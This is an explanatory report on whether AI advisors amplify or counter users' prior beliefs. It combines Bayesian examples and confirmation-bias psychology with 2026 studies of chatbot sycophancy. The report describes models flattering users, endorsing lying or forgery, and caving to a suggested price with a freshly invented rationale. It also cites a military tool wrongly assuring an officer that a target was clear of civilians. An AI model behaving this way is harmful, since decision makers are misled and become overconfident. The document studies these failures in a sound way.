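# Designing AI advisors that counter rather than amplify a decision maker's priors

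## What does it mean for advice to amplify or counter what someone already believes?

An AI advisor is an AI model that a person consults while making a decision, such as a chatbot on a phone or a planning tool in a military headquarters. Most people who consult one already have a view. They may want to launch a product, or think a rival government is bluffing. Advice amplifies that view when it leaves them surer than the evidence warrants, and counters it when it supplies the facts and competing explanations they had left out, so that their confidence matches the evidence. Attempts to build advisors that counter a user's view draw on the psychology of judgment, research into how AI models respond to their users, and procedures that intelligence agencies adopted to guard their analysts against bias.

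A president who already favours a plan might ask an AI model about it, get the same view back in the even tone of a briefing paper, and mistake it for a second, independent opinion. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, an opinion essay in TIME, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns of AI amplifying leaders' biases and "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Yarhi-Milo, dean of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, studies how leaders decide to use force.

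*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes TIME's account of a December 2025 meeting, held when US President Donald Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats. Trump asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok's answer was that Maduro was a repressive dictator with very little public support and that many people there would likely celebrate. The mission to seize Maduro took place a month later, celebrations broke out, and officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. Nothing in this account shows that the answer was slanted, and it may have been right.

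### The proposals for an advisor that disagrees

Computer scientists call it sycophancy when an AI model fits its answer to the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, applies the idea to military decision-support tools. In an example from the Asser Institute, where Kwik is a researcher, a model tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. The institute attributes this tendency to training, in which human raters give higher scores to answers that agree with them and the model learns from those scores. Kwik theorises that sycophancy does harm first by aggravating the biases an officer already has and later by leading the whole organisation to trust the tool too much. Kwik thinks retraining the model would help but could never remove the problem entirely, so officers would also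 need training in how to use the tool.

Others want to build disagreement into the advisor. *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff College, proposes an AI "Chief Skeptic". It would use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a structured analytic technique, which is a fixed written procedure that intelligence analysts learn in order to limit bias. This one scores each piece of evidence against every hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The Chief Skeptic would also reject vague assurances such as "it's likely" and require a number. Woolley and McConnell write that before the space shuttle Challenger launched in the cold, it would have demanded the probability of catastrophic failure given the temperature data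 on the O-ring seals, and that before the Iraq War it would have made policymakers weigh the possibility that Saddam Hussein was bluffing about his weapons.

In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian Navy commander, goes further and proposes a "Dissent Mode" in which planners instruct the AI to argue against the commander's preferred course of action. Srivatsan wants armed forces to treat agreement without dissent as a system warning. Commanders would also have to name in advance the observable conditions that would prove their plan's assumptions wrong. Srivatsan writes that the models can generate unlikely and dangerous scenarios, but briefing systems tag them "low confidence" and put them in annexes that commanders never read.

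These are arguments rather than proof. Every case that Woolley and McConnell cite, including the Bay of Pigs, Kodak and the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, is a disaster, and they chose the cases knowing how each one ended. A skeptic that held up every bold venture until there was proof would also have stopped some successes, which their essay doesn't count. Srivatsan blames AI reinforcement of doctrine for several failures in the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, but some of them have simpler explanations. In one, according to Srivatsan, US targeting systems marked a primary school as a military site from satellite imagery taken nine years before the building was converted. Outdated imagery is enough to explain that grave error. Better evidence that agreeable answers do damage comes from a Princeton paper, quoted in Defense One (2026), which found that a popular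 chatbot's default replies raised people's confidence while "bringing them no closer to the truth". None of the proposals includes a standard for telling useful disagreement from useless disagreement.

### Priors, likelihood ratios and posteriors

Probability offers such a standard. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence at hand, and the posterior is the probability they should give it after taking that evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to get from the prior to the posterior, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 70%, for example, is odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

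McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, works through the rule using an imaginary planet with equal numbers of two creatures, Gloms and Fizos. Ten per cent of Gloms wear hula hoops and 50% of Fizos do. You meet a creature and ask whether it wears one. A "yes" is five times more probable from a Fizo, so your confidence that you have met a Glom should fall from 50% to 17%. A "no" is 1.8 times more probable from a Glom (90% against 50%), so your confidence should rise, but only to 64%. Both answers are informative, but "yes" is more so. Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio, the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses, is far from one. If both creatures wore hula hoops equally often, the ratio would be one and the answer should not change your confidence.

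A chatbot with a sound grasp of Venezuelan opinion would probably have predicted celebrations, as Grok did. A chatbot that told the president what he seemed to want to hear might have done the same, since he was ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats. The accuracy of Grok's prediction therefore does little to show which kind of chatbot he was consulting.

### What confirmation bias covers

Confirmation bias means searching for, interpreting or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. These are different faults, and an advisor that corrects one may not correct the others.

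The most familiar error is one-sided search. A manager who wants to launch a product calls the customers who asked for it but not those who left. One-sided reading can happen even when the manager has all the evidence: he accepts a favourable survey at once but searches an unfavourable one for flaws in the sample. Neglect of alternatives is harder to notice. Strong early orders could come from a good product or from a temporary discount, and a manager who never thinks of the discount cannot work out a likelihood ratio, which needs two hypotheses. People may also fail to lower their confidence when the evidence for it is discredited. Suppose a survey with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the manager's confidence from 70% to 82%, and the polling firm then withdraws the survey as faulty. The manager should go back to 70%, because nothing now supports the increase.

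Each of these habits can be reasonable, which makes the bias hard to diagnose from outside. McKenzie notes that people are more skeptical of information that contradicts their beliefs, and often they should be. If someone tells you that the Earth is cone-shaped, it makes more sense to doubt them than to change your mind about the Earth's shape. Prior knowledge also properly affects how we read ambiguous signs. If an old friend doesn't return your smile across a room, they probably didn't see you, but if someone known to be distant does the same, it may well be a snub. People may still let their beliefs influence them too much, but McKenzie thinks it is hard to know when they do, because there is no clear benchmark for how much is too much.

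McKenzie's review concludes that neither lopsided testing nor lopsided evaluation seems to produce unwarranted confidence by itself, but certain combinations of them do. In one experiment McKenzie reports, participants faced a problem with figures like those for the hula hoops. After an answer that favoured their hypothesis, they were 62% confident in it, close to the correct 64%. After an answer that counted against it, their confidence fell only to 27%, when it should have fallen to 17%. The contrary answer changed their confidence more than the favourable one did, but by less than its greater strength warranted. An advisor could help here just by stating how strong the existing evidence is, without adding any new facts or objections.

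### Why looking for support can be sensible

Many accounts of confirmation bias go back to a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Most guessed something like "increasing by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and 14, 16, 18, heard "yes" each time and grew confident. The rule was "increasing numbers". Only a triple that broke their guess, such as 2, 4, 7, could have shown them their mistake. Wason concluded that people look for evidence that confirms their guesses when they ought to try to refute them.

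Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that the lesson of Wason's puzzle depends on how he built it. His participants used what Klayman and Ha call a positive test strategy, which means checking cases where you expect to find what you are looking for. The strategy failed because the true rule was broader than the participants' guess. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to advertise a product. If any visual medium works, running more commercials will never reveal the error, because they will all succeed. But if only prime-time commercials work, the belief is too broad, and running commercials is the only way to find out. The manufacturer would learn nothing from trying radio, which would fail as expected.

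The useful test is the one most likely to prove you wrong, and that is often a test of a case you expect to succeed. Suppose 10 of 100 possible advertising methods work, and a manager picks 10 that he expects to work. If 4 of his picks are duds, then 4 of the methods that do work must be among the 90 he rejected. Testing one of his picks will reveal a mistake 40% of the time, compared with about 4% for testing a method he rejected. Klayman and Ha prove more generally that when the thing sought is rare and the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really exist, testing cases expected to succeed turns up more refutations than testing cases expected to fail. They argue that these conditions are common, since people mostly theorise about minorities such as the sick, the successful or stars with planets.

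Where to look for errors also depends on which mistakes would be worse. A personnel director who most wants to avoid hiring someone incompetent should examine the applicants judged competent. A doctor dealing with a dangerous infectious disease should look again at the patients who tested negative. An advisor that followed the rule "always send the user to look where the plan predicts failure" would therefore often waste the user's time, even though it would seem commendably critical.

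### One plan, six facts

Consider a manager who gives a plan a 70% chance of success. Six facts bear on it, and the manager has seen none of them. Three favour success, each of them twice as probable if the plan will succeed as if it will fail. The other three favour failure by the same ratio. The facts are independent, in the sense that once you know whether the plan will succeed, learning one fact tells you nothing about the rest. (If the three favourable facts all came from one sales report, they would count for less than three.)

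The manager who sees all six facts multiplies the odds of 2.33 by 2 three times and divides them by 2 three times, so the odds don't change and 70% is the right answer. If an advisor shows only the favourable facts, the manager multiplies the odds by 8 and gets 18.7, or about 95%; with only the unfavourable facts, the manager divides them by 8 and gets 0.29, or about 23%. The table also includes a colleague who starts at 30%.

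| Facts the advisor shows | Manager who starts at 70% | Colleague who starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 70% | 30% |
| Only the three favourable | 95% | 77% |
| Only the three unfavourable | 23% | 5% |

Every fact in the table is true, but four of the six resulting beliefs are wrong. A sycophantic advisor shows the manager the good news and the colleague the bad, which widens their disagreement from 40 points to 90. An advisor that always opposes the user does the reverse. The manager falls to 23% and the colleague rises to 77%, so they have roughly swapped positions. They still disagree by more than 50 points, and their beliefs are no closer to the evidence than they were with the sycophantic advisor. This is overcorrection, which replaces a bias toward the user's view with a bias against it.

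A model can amplify a manager's belief without selecting facts. Suppose it has no evidence of its own and repeats the manager's 70% estimate in confident prose. A manager who mistakes this for a second, independent assessment of equal weight will multiply the odds by 2.33 again and arrive at 84%, a numerical example of Yarhi-Milo's worry.

The errors shrink if the manager knows how the advisor chose which facts to report. McKenzie argues more generally that one-sided search need not bias a conclusion if the person allows for it when judging the result. A manager who knows that the advisor passes on only good news, and that nearly every plan has some, will give three favorable facts very little weight. Users of an AI model rarely know how it chose, because they see an answer with no record of what the model left out.

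### Countering a prior without contradicting the person

Contradiction is therefore a poor measure of whether an advisor has done its job. If five of the six facts instead favoured success and one favoured failure, the manager's correct posterior would be 97%, and an honest advisor would agree with the manager. Under Srivatsan's rule, that agreement would be a fault unless the advisor had also argued the other side. If five facts favoured failure and one favoured success, the correct posterior would be 13%, and the same advisor would say that the plan will probably fail. In both cases, the advisor chooses which facts to show without regard to the manager's opinion, and the final judgment fits the evidence.

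A manager's prior may also be justified. If seven of the firm's last ten launches succeeded and this one resembles them, 70% summarises evidence, and an advisor that pushes the manager toward 50% for the sake of balance discards that evidence. The right advice also depends on which facts the prior already reflects. Suppose the manager already knew the three favourable facts and reached 70% because of them. Repeating those facts should not change the estimate, and only the three unfavourable facts are new. An advisor that presents only those, and brings the manager down to 23%, is correct, although the same reply misled the manager who had seen none of the six. An advisor can't tell the two managers apart without finding out why they hold their beliefs, and neither the Chief Skeptic nor Dissent Mode, as their proponents describe them, is meant to do that.

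A manager whom an AI model talks out of a prior may only be exchanging it for the model's. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would lean toward. The participants, who weren't told about the lean, chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Since both options were defensible, the study can't show that anyone ended up with a worse answer, but it does show how easily an advisor can settle a question that the evidence leaves open.

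Finally, a decision depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Two managers can agree that the plan has a 70% chance of success and still choose differently. If a manager would gain three times as much from success as she would lose from failure, going ahead makes sense at any chance above 25%. If she would lose three times as much from failure as she would gain from success, it makes sense only above 75%, and she is right to decline. Neither manager has made an error for an advisor to correct, because they differ in what they stand to lose and how much they mind losing it. Preferences are not always easy to separate from beliefs, though. A manager's figure for the gain may itself be a sales forecast, which evidence can show to be wrong, unlike a taste for bold ventures.

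## Do AI models side with the person asking, and does that push people further the same way?

AI models tend to side with the person asking. Whether this pushes people further the same way is less certain, because two experiments from 2026 had conflicting results. In one, an ordinary chatbot made people surer of their answers, most of which were wrong. In the other, an ordinary chatbot favoured whichever option each person was already leaning toward, yet people who had started on opposite sides ended up closer together.

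### Why training can reward agreement

A chatbot first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. People then compare pairs of its replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the company adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score well with the second model. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards whatever raters like, and raters often can't tell whether a reply is true. Suppose two replies look equally accurate, and raters pick the one that agrees with the user 55 times out of 100. If nothing else separates the two kinds of reply over many thousands of comparisons, the chatbot learns to agree even from this slight preference.

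People do seem to prefer replies that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues showed people replies about personal conflicts. Participants rated replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies saying they were in the wrong, and rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues think that training on user satisfaction has probably already pushed models toward appeasing users, and that developers have little commercial reason to correct this.

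That comparison is between approval and condemnation, though, and people unsurprisingly prefer approval. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning. Participants found the more encouraging version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. These differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that users will reward ever more flattery, so training a model on user ratings may make it more agreeable only up to a point.

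Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest other possible causes: a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to verify it, or may favour replies consistent with what the user has already said. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who traced agreement to the later layers of a model's network, where the user's opinion can override what the model has learned. Batista and Griffiths leave open how much each cause contributes.

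### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and report that they affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Judging by the paper's charts, this appears to mean percentage points, not a relative increase. On general requests for advice, human advisors (newspaper columnists and Reddit users) endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher, or about 87% (a 48% relative increase would have given 58%). On posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time and humans 0%, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models also endorsed users' actions 47% of the time when users described lying, forgery or other harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

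The rates for advice and harmful conduct count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The Reddit result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had condemned. That choice set the human rate at zero, while a model answering at random would have sided with the poster half the time. The models are also old by now. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report running the tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

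Conlon and Schwardmann ran a cleaner test on 54 models from eight companies, keeping the question the same and changing only the user's view. For each of 30 decisions, they wrote two opening messages in which the user leaned in opposite directions, then had another AI model count the arguments for each side in the replies. On average, each of the 54 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Since 2024, newer models have been slightly more one-sided, but the trend is small enough to be chance. The researchers told the models to be friendly and to answer in about two sentences, which leaves little room for the other side, so longer replies might be more balanced. The paper is from May 2026 and doesn't cover later models.

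Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, collected more than 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, two of the smaller commercial models, on what to charge for a premium T-shirt that costs $12 to make. With no outside suggestion, Claude recommended $64 on average and GPT $57. When the request mentioned that someone had suggested $52, Claude's average fell by about $5, and it recommended exactly $52 in 23% of runs. The drop was $2.66 when the suggestion came from an intern and $7.92 when it came from the consulting firm McKinsey.

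Some of this is reasonable, since a professional firm's price is evidence, and better evidence than an intern's guess. Both models also gave less weight to absurd suggestions. A suggested price of $1,000 raised Claude's average by 48 cents and GPT's by $5.55.

In other runs, the model gave its price first. The researchers then asked whether it was sure and relayed the same suggestion. Claude switched to $52 in 99.6% of these conversations. The suggestion contained no more information about T-shirts than before, so its value as evidence can't explain the increase from 23%. GPT switched less often, moving to its equivalent low price, $47, in 26% of conversations after one challenge and in 69% after up to five.

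In one conversation, Claude recommended pricing a shirt at $48, was told that an intern preferred $160, and switched to $160 with a new argument that the shirt was a luxury good. A manager who saw only the final answer would find a confident case for $160 and no sign that the figure had come from the intern. Cohen and Hage-Youssef always accompanied the question "Are you sure?" with a rival price and its source, though they sometimes write as if the question alone were enough to overturn a recommendation. Their experiment had no human decision makers, so it doesn't show how managers would act on the advice.

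### How agreeable examples can mislead a rational person

Batista and Griffiths find that a sycophantic chatbot would make someone who reasons perfectly more confident without making them better informed, as long as they don't realise how the chatbot picks its examples. This would happen even if the person had no confirmation bias.

Suppose a manager gives a plan a 70% chance of success and asks a chatbot for reports that bear on it. Each report is favourable with probability two-thirds if the plan will succeed and one-third if it will fail, so a favourable report doubles the odds of success and an unfavourable one halves them. An honest chatbot chooses reports without favouring either side. If the plan will in fact fail, nine of its reports will typically include three favourable and six unfavourable. Together they divide the manager's odds of success, initially 2.33 to 1, by 8, and the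 manager's confidence falls to 23%.

A sycophantic chatbot starts from the manager's stated belief that the plan will succeed and produces the reports that would be typical if that were true, six favourable and three unfavourable. The manager's odds of success grow by a factor of 8, and confidence rises to 95%. The manager weighs every report correctly in both cases. Because a third of the reports are unfavourable, they don't look like flattery.

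Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let h be any hypothesis and d₀ what the person knows at the start. The person's belief in h is p(h | d₀), the probability of h given d₀. They tell the chatbot their guess, g, and receive an example, d. Bayes' rule gives their new belief:

p(h | d₀, d) = p(d | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ Z(d)

Here Z(d) is the overall probability the person would assign to seeing d. It is the probability of d under each hypothesis, multiplied by the person's belief in that hypothesis and summed over all hypotheses.

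An honest chatbot draws each example d from the true process. Each example shifts belief toward the hypotheses that predicted it better, and after many examples belief concentrates on the hypothesis that best predicts the process. If one hypothesis matches the process exactly, belief in it approaches 100%.

A sycophantic chatbot draws d from p(d | g) instead, which means that it produces the examples the guess predicts. Batista and Griffiths assume that people pick their guess in proportion to their beliefs, so that someone who gives a hypothesis 70% names it 70% of the time. The chance that d appears is then p(d | g) × p(g | d₀), summed over all possible guesses, which is the same sum as Z(d). The person's average new belief is each possible new belief weighted by the chance of the example that leads to it:

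Sum over d of Z(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ Z(d)] = p(h | d₀) × (sum over d of p(d | h)) = p(h | d₀)

Z(d) cancels, and the probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to one, so the average new belief equals the old belief. The same holds for every later round.

Individuals' confidence does change, however. Someone who states a guess and sticks to it keeps seeing examples that the guess predicts, and grows certain of it. If 100 managers start out 70% confident that a plan will succeed, about 70 will guess success and about 30 will guess failure, and each will become nearly certain of their guess. Their average confidence in success will still be about 70%, but the plan's real prospects will have had no influence on which managers became certain of success and which of failure.

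The result depends partly on how people choose their guess. If all 100 managers named the outcome they thought more likely, all of them would end up nearly certain of success, and the average would move too. The result depends more on the managers believing that the reports are a fair sample. A manager who knew that the chatbot had based the reports on the guess should stay at 70%. The United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a separate proof from February 2026, by Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues, that agreeable chatbots can lead even a perfectly rational person into delusion.

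### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the theory on 557 people recruited online, using a version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 puzzle in which the hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Unlike Wason's participants, these people could not propose their own triples. In each of three rounds, they saw a triple, wrote down the rule they suspected and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first triple was always 2, 4, 6, and the later ones came from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with one of five sets of instructions.

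| What the chatbot's instructions were | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random even numbers from a prepared list | 29.5% |
| Show even numbers that break the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the person's thinking (nothing about which numbers to show) | 11.8% |
| Show even numbers that fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game (nothing further) | 5.9% |

The last row shows the default chatbot, which did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. It also raised people's confidence by 5.4 points between the first round and the last, while the confirming chatbot raised it by 9.5. Confidence fell by 20.6 points among people who saw triples that contradicted their guess and by 56.8 among those who saw random ones. Most of the random group still had the wrong rule at the end, so a large loss of confidence was the right response for them. Defense One quoted this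 Princeton finding.

The gap between the default chatbot and the random triples is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the smaller gaps is weaker. Chance could explain the difference between confirming and disconfirming triples (p = 0.143), and the difference between the default chatbot and disconfirming triples only just passes a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Batista and Griffiths call the default and confirming chatbots statistically equivalent in how many people found the rule, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is twice the default chatbot's success rate.

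More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the people who left were the most confused, the random group's results look better than they should. This probably doesn't overturn the main result, because even if everyone who dropped out of the random group left before naming a rule and would have failed, the group's success rate would still be about 25%. The confidence figures are more likely to be biased, since people who left may have felt differently from those who stayed.

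The random triples, chosen without regard to what people believed, helped about twice as many people as triples chosen to contradict their guesses. A likely reason is that contradicting a guess tests only that guess. In the paper's example, someone who suspects "increases by 2" might see 2, 8, 14. That rules out the guess but still fits "increasing even numbers", which is also wrong. Random even numbers are usually out of order, which rules out both. An advisor that picks evidence to oppose the user still lets the user's view decide what evidence appears.

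The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it shows that the default chatbot was a much worse source of examples than a random list, but not that people would have done better alone. Also, in most real decisions, no advisor has a list of examples certain to fit the truth.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann, economists at Carnegie Mellon University, did include such a group. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each 10 decisions from a set of 30. They took the set from other economists' earlier work so that they couldn't pick tasks to suit a result. Participants had to divide money between savings and shares, estimate a tax bill, decide how much to give a stranger, or say how far they supported a policy that raised both incomes and prices.

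For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either went straight to the final choice or first talked to an ordinary chatbot or the more encouraging version. The conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes, and participants could open with a ready-made message that mentioned their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up, had an AI model mark which ones appeared in each conversation, and checked its ratings against those of human assistants. About 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, and the rest opposed it. The chatbot was also more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical, in all 30 tasks.

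But the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Among people who decided without a chatbot, those who leaned up (toward giving more money, for example) and those who leaned down made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely people's choices vary. Among people who used the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. The two groups moved toward each other by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in only 10 of them by more than chance would readily explain. It grew noticeably in one task, which asked how much people would pay for coffee. The average reduction was smaller, about 0.13, when Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in three either-or tasks with how certain people were about them.

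Sycophancy still mattered. In the more encouraging version, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and the narrowing shrank to 0.03, which was not statistically significant. The chatbots also narrowed differences between people less on tasks where their arguments were more one-sided. The balance of arguments predicted this better than agreement or flattery did, so what the chatbot leaves out seems to matter more than a polite tone.

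Bringing people's answers closer together doesn't necessarily improve their judgment. If one person is right and another wrong, meeting in the middle makes the first one less accurate. Tasks of taste, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, have no correct answer, and people may have just absorbed the chatbot's opinion. The seven tasks with a correct answer provide better evidence. On those, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after using the ordinary chatbot than without one, a modest gain in accuracy even though the chatbot was sycophantic.

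The encouraging version improved accuracy less. The estimated improvement ranged from 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the statistical adjustments, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. But it made people at least as certain of their answers as the ordinary chatbot did, and more certain on tasks that were a matter of taste. It also pushed people with opposite leanings about 0.12 standard deviations further apart in their confidence that their side was right, even though their choices stayed about as far apart as without a chatbot.

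Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, most of whom did not predict the results. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% expected it to push people further apart. Only six predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring people together and that sycophancy would work against this.

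Actual use could still make matters worse than the experiment suggests if the people most at risk use AI the most. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of this. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, and participants mostly wanted a chatbot's help with complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer.

### How one-sided advice can moderate a choice

An advisor can give more arguments for a view than against it and still weaken a person's confidence in that view, if the person already knew the supporting arguments. Suppose the manager reached 70% because of three favourable facts, and a chatbot repeats those three and adds two unfavourable facts that the manager didn't know. Then 60% of its points support the plan, close to the 62% in the experiment. The repeated facts shouldn't change the manager's estimate. If each new fact has a likelihood ratio of 2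 against success, the two together cut the odds of success from 2.33 to 0.58, so the manager's confidence should fall to 37%.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest one possible explanation is that people who lean one way are more likely to have overlooked the considerations on the other side. They also suggest that a little flattery makes criticism easier to accept, and that users may have learned to discount a chatbot's praise. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does provide evidence against some others. The chatbot's arguments mattered, which they shouldn't have if people had moved only because a conversation gave them more time to think. Accuracy also improved, which it shouldn't have if the conversations had merely made people's choices more random.

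One of the published conversations shows how a friendly chatbot can supply new information. A participant was deciding how many dull counting jobs to take at 25 cents each and was leaning toward many. The chatbot agreed that more jobs would mean more money, but warned that the work could feel longer than expected. When the participant mentioned doing 20 jobs, the chatbot estimated that 20 would take 20 to 40 minutes and earn $5. When it learned that there was no way to back out, it suggested choosing a number the participant could finish even if the work became tedious. The participant chose 10. A single conversation proves little, and 10 may not have been the best number, but the time estimate was useful whichever way the participant was leaning.

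### Political attitudes and personal conflicts

These tasks rarely touched on anything participants cared about deeply. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied four political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to different conditions. In Batista and Griffiths' summary, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led people to rate themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, and chatbots explicitly instructed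 to agree or disagree changed them only some of the time.

In Cheng and colleagues' most realistic experiment on quarrels, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat people's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable in half of the conversations, and as unreasonable and unacceptable in the other half. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving version, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a single reply.

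The two versions of the chatbot pushed people in opposite directions, and everyone in these experiments received advice, so the difference could come from approval that made people smug, condemnation that made them contrite, or both. It is also unclear which group judged better in the live conversations, because the researchers knew only the participant's side of each quarrel, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined quarrels are better evidence because the forum had found the person at fault, so the approving replies moved people away from outsiders' verdict.

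The experiments also bear on Yarhi-Milo's worry that leaders will mistake their own assumptions for objective analysis. Participants called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the 2025 preprint Cheng and colleagues report that participants praised its objectivity about as often as the disapproving chatbot's. In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, participants who thought the advice more objective were also more strongly affected by it. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI model made them trust it less, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

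### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, Batista and Griffiths compared it with better sources of examples, and Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the people who decided alone, their main result would have been that a more sycophantic chatbot leaves people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than a less sycophantic one. That would have been another accurate warning about sycophancy, but an ordinary chatbot can still be better than no advice, even if a less sycophantic version would be better still.

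It also matters whether the user has any other evidence. In the number game, people's only evidence was the triples they saw, and after the first round every triple came from the chatbot. The rule was also broader than most people's guesses, as in Wason's original puzzle, and confirming examples are least useful when that is true. In the 30 decisions, participants had read a full description of the problem and answered questions about it before the conversation. They could check the chatbot's arguments against what they knew, and it could help them with arithmetic or a consideration they had forgotten.

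In a personal quarrel, the user is the chatbot's only source. The chatbot can't supply facts the user left out, but it can ask about them or point out how things may look to the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that the approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than the disapproving ones.

Finally, the studies measured different things. Batista and Griffiths, and Rathje and colleagues, found that agreeable chatbots made people more confident, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result concerns choices. Their encouraging chatbot had little effect on how far apart people's choices were but widened the differences in their confidence, so the findings are compatible. Confidence can matter even when it doesn't change the choice, since a manager who is too sure of a plan may choose the same plan as a more doubtful manager but skip the insurance or ignore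 later warnings.

A president who asks a chatbot about a plan after reading several intelligence assessments is more like Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, while one who relies on the chatbot for all the facts is more like the people in the number game. But presidents and managers may return to the same question for weeks, and the conversations in these studies lasted at most a few minutes or a few rounds. The pricing experiment gives some reason to expect that longer conversations would be worse. When an outside voice favoured $160 for the T-shirt, Claude gave in 13% of the time after one challenge and 83% of the time after up to five.

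## What are structured analytic techniques, and how are they meant to work?

Structured analytic techniques make people reason on paper, in a fixed order, so that they don't give an advantage to the answer they already favour. Each technique requires a step that people tend to skip, such as listing rival explanations or writing down a plan's assumptions. Intelligence agencies adopted them with little testing because they seemed sensible. The best known, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), can lead to the wrong answer even when an analyst follows it correctly.

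### How the techniques spread

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), devised analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for analysts working on especially difficult problems. He explained it in a chapter of the same name in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Heuer wrote that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the evidence supports it. If it does, they look no further. This is satisficing, or taking the first answer that seems good enough. An analyst who stops there won't notice that most of the supporting evidence usually fits other explanations too.

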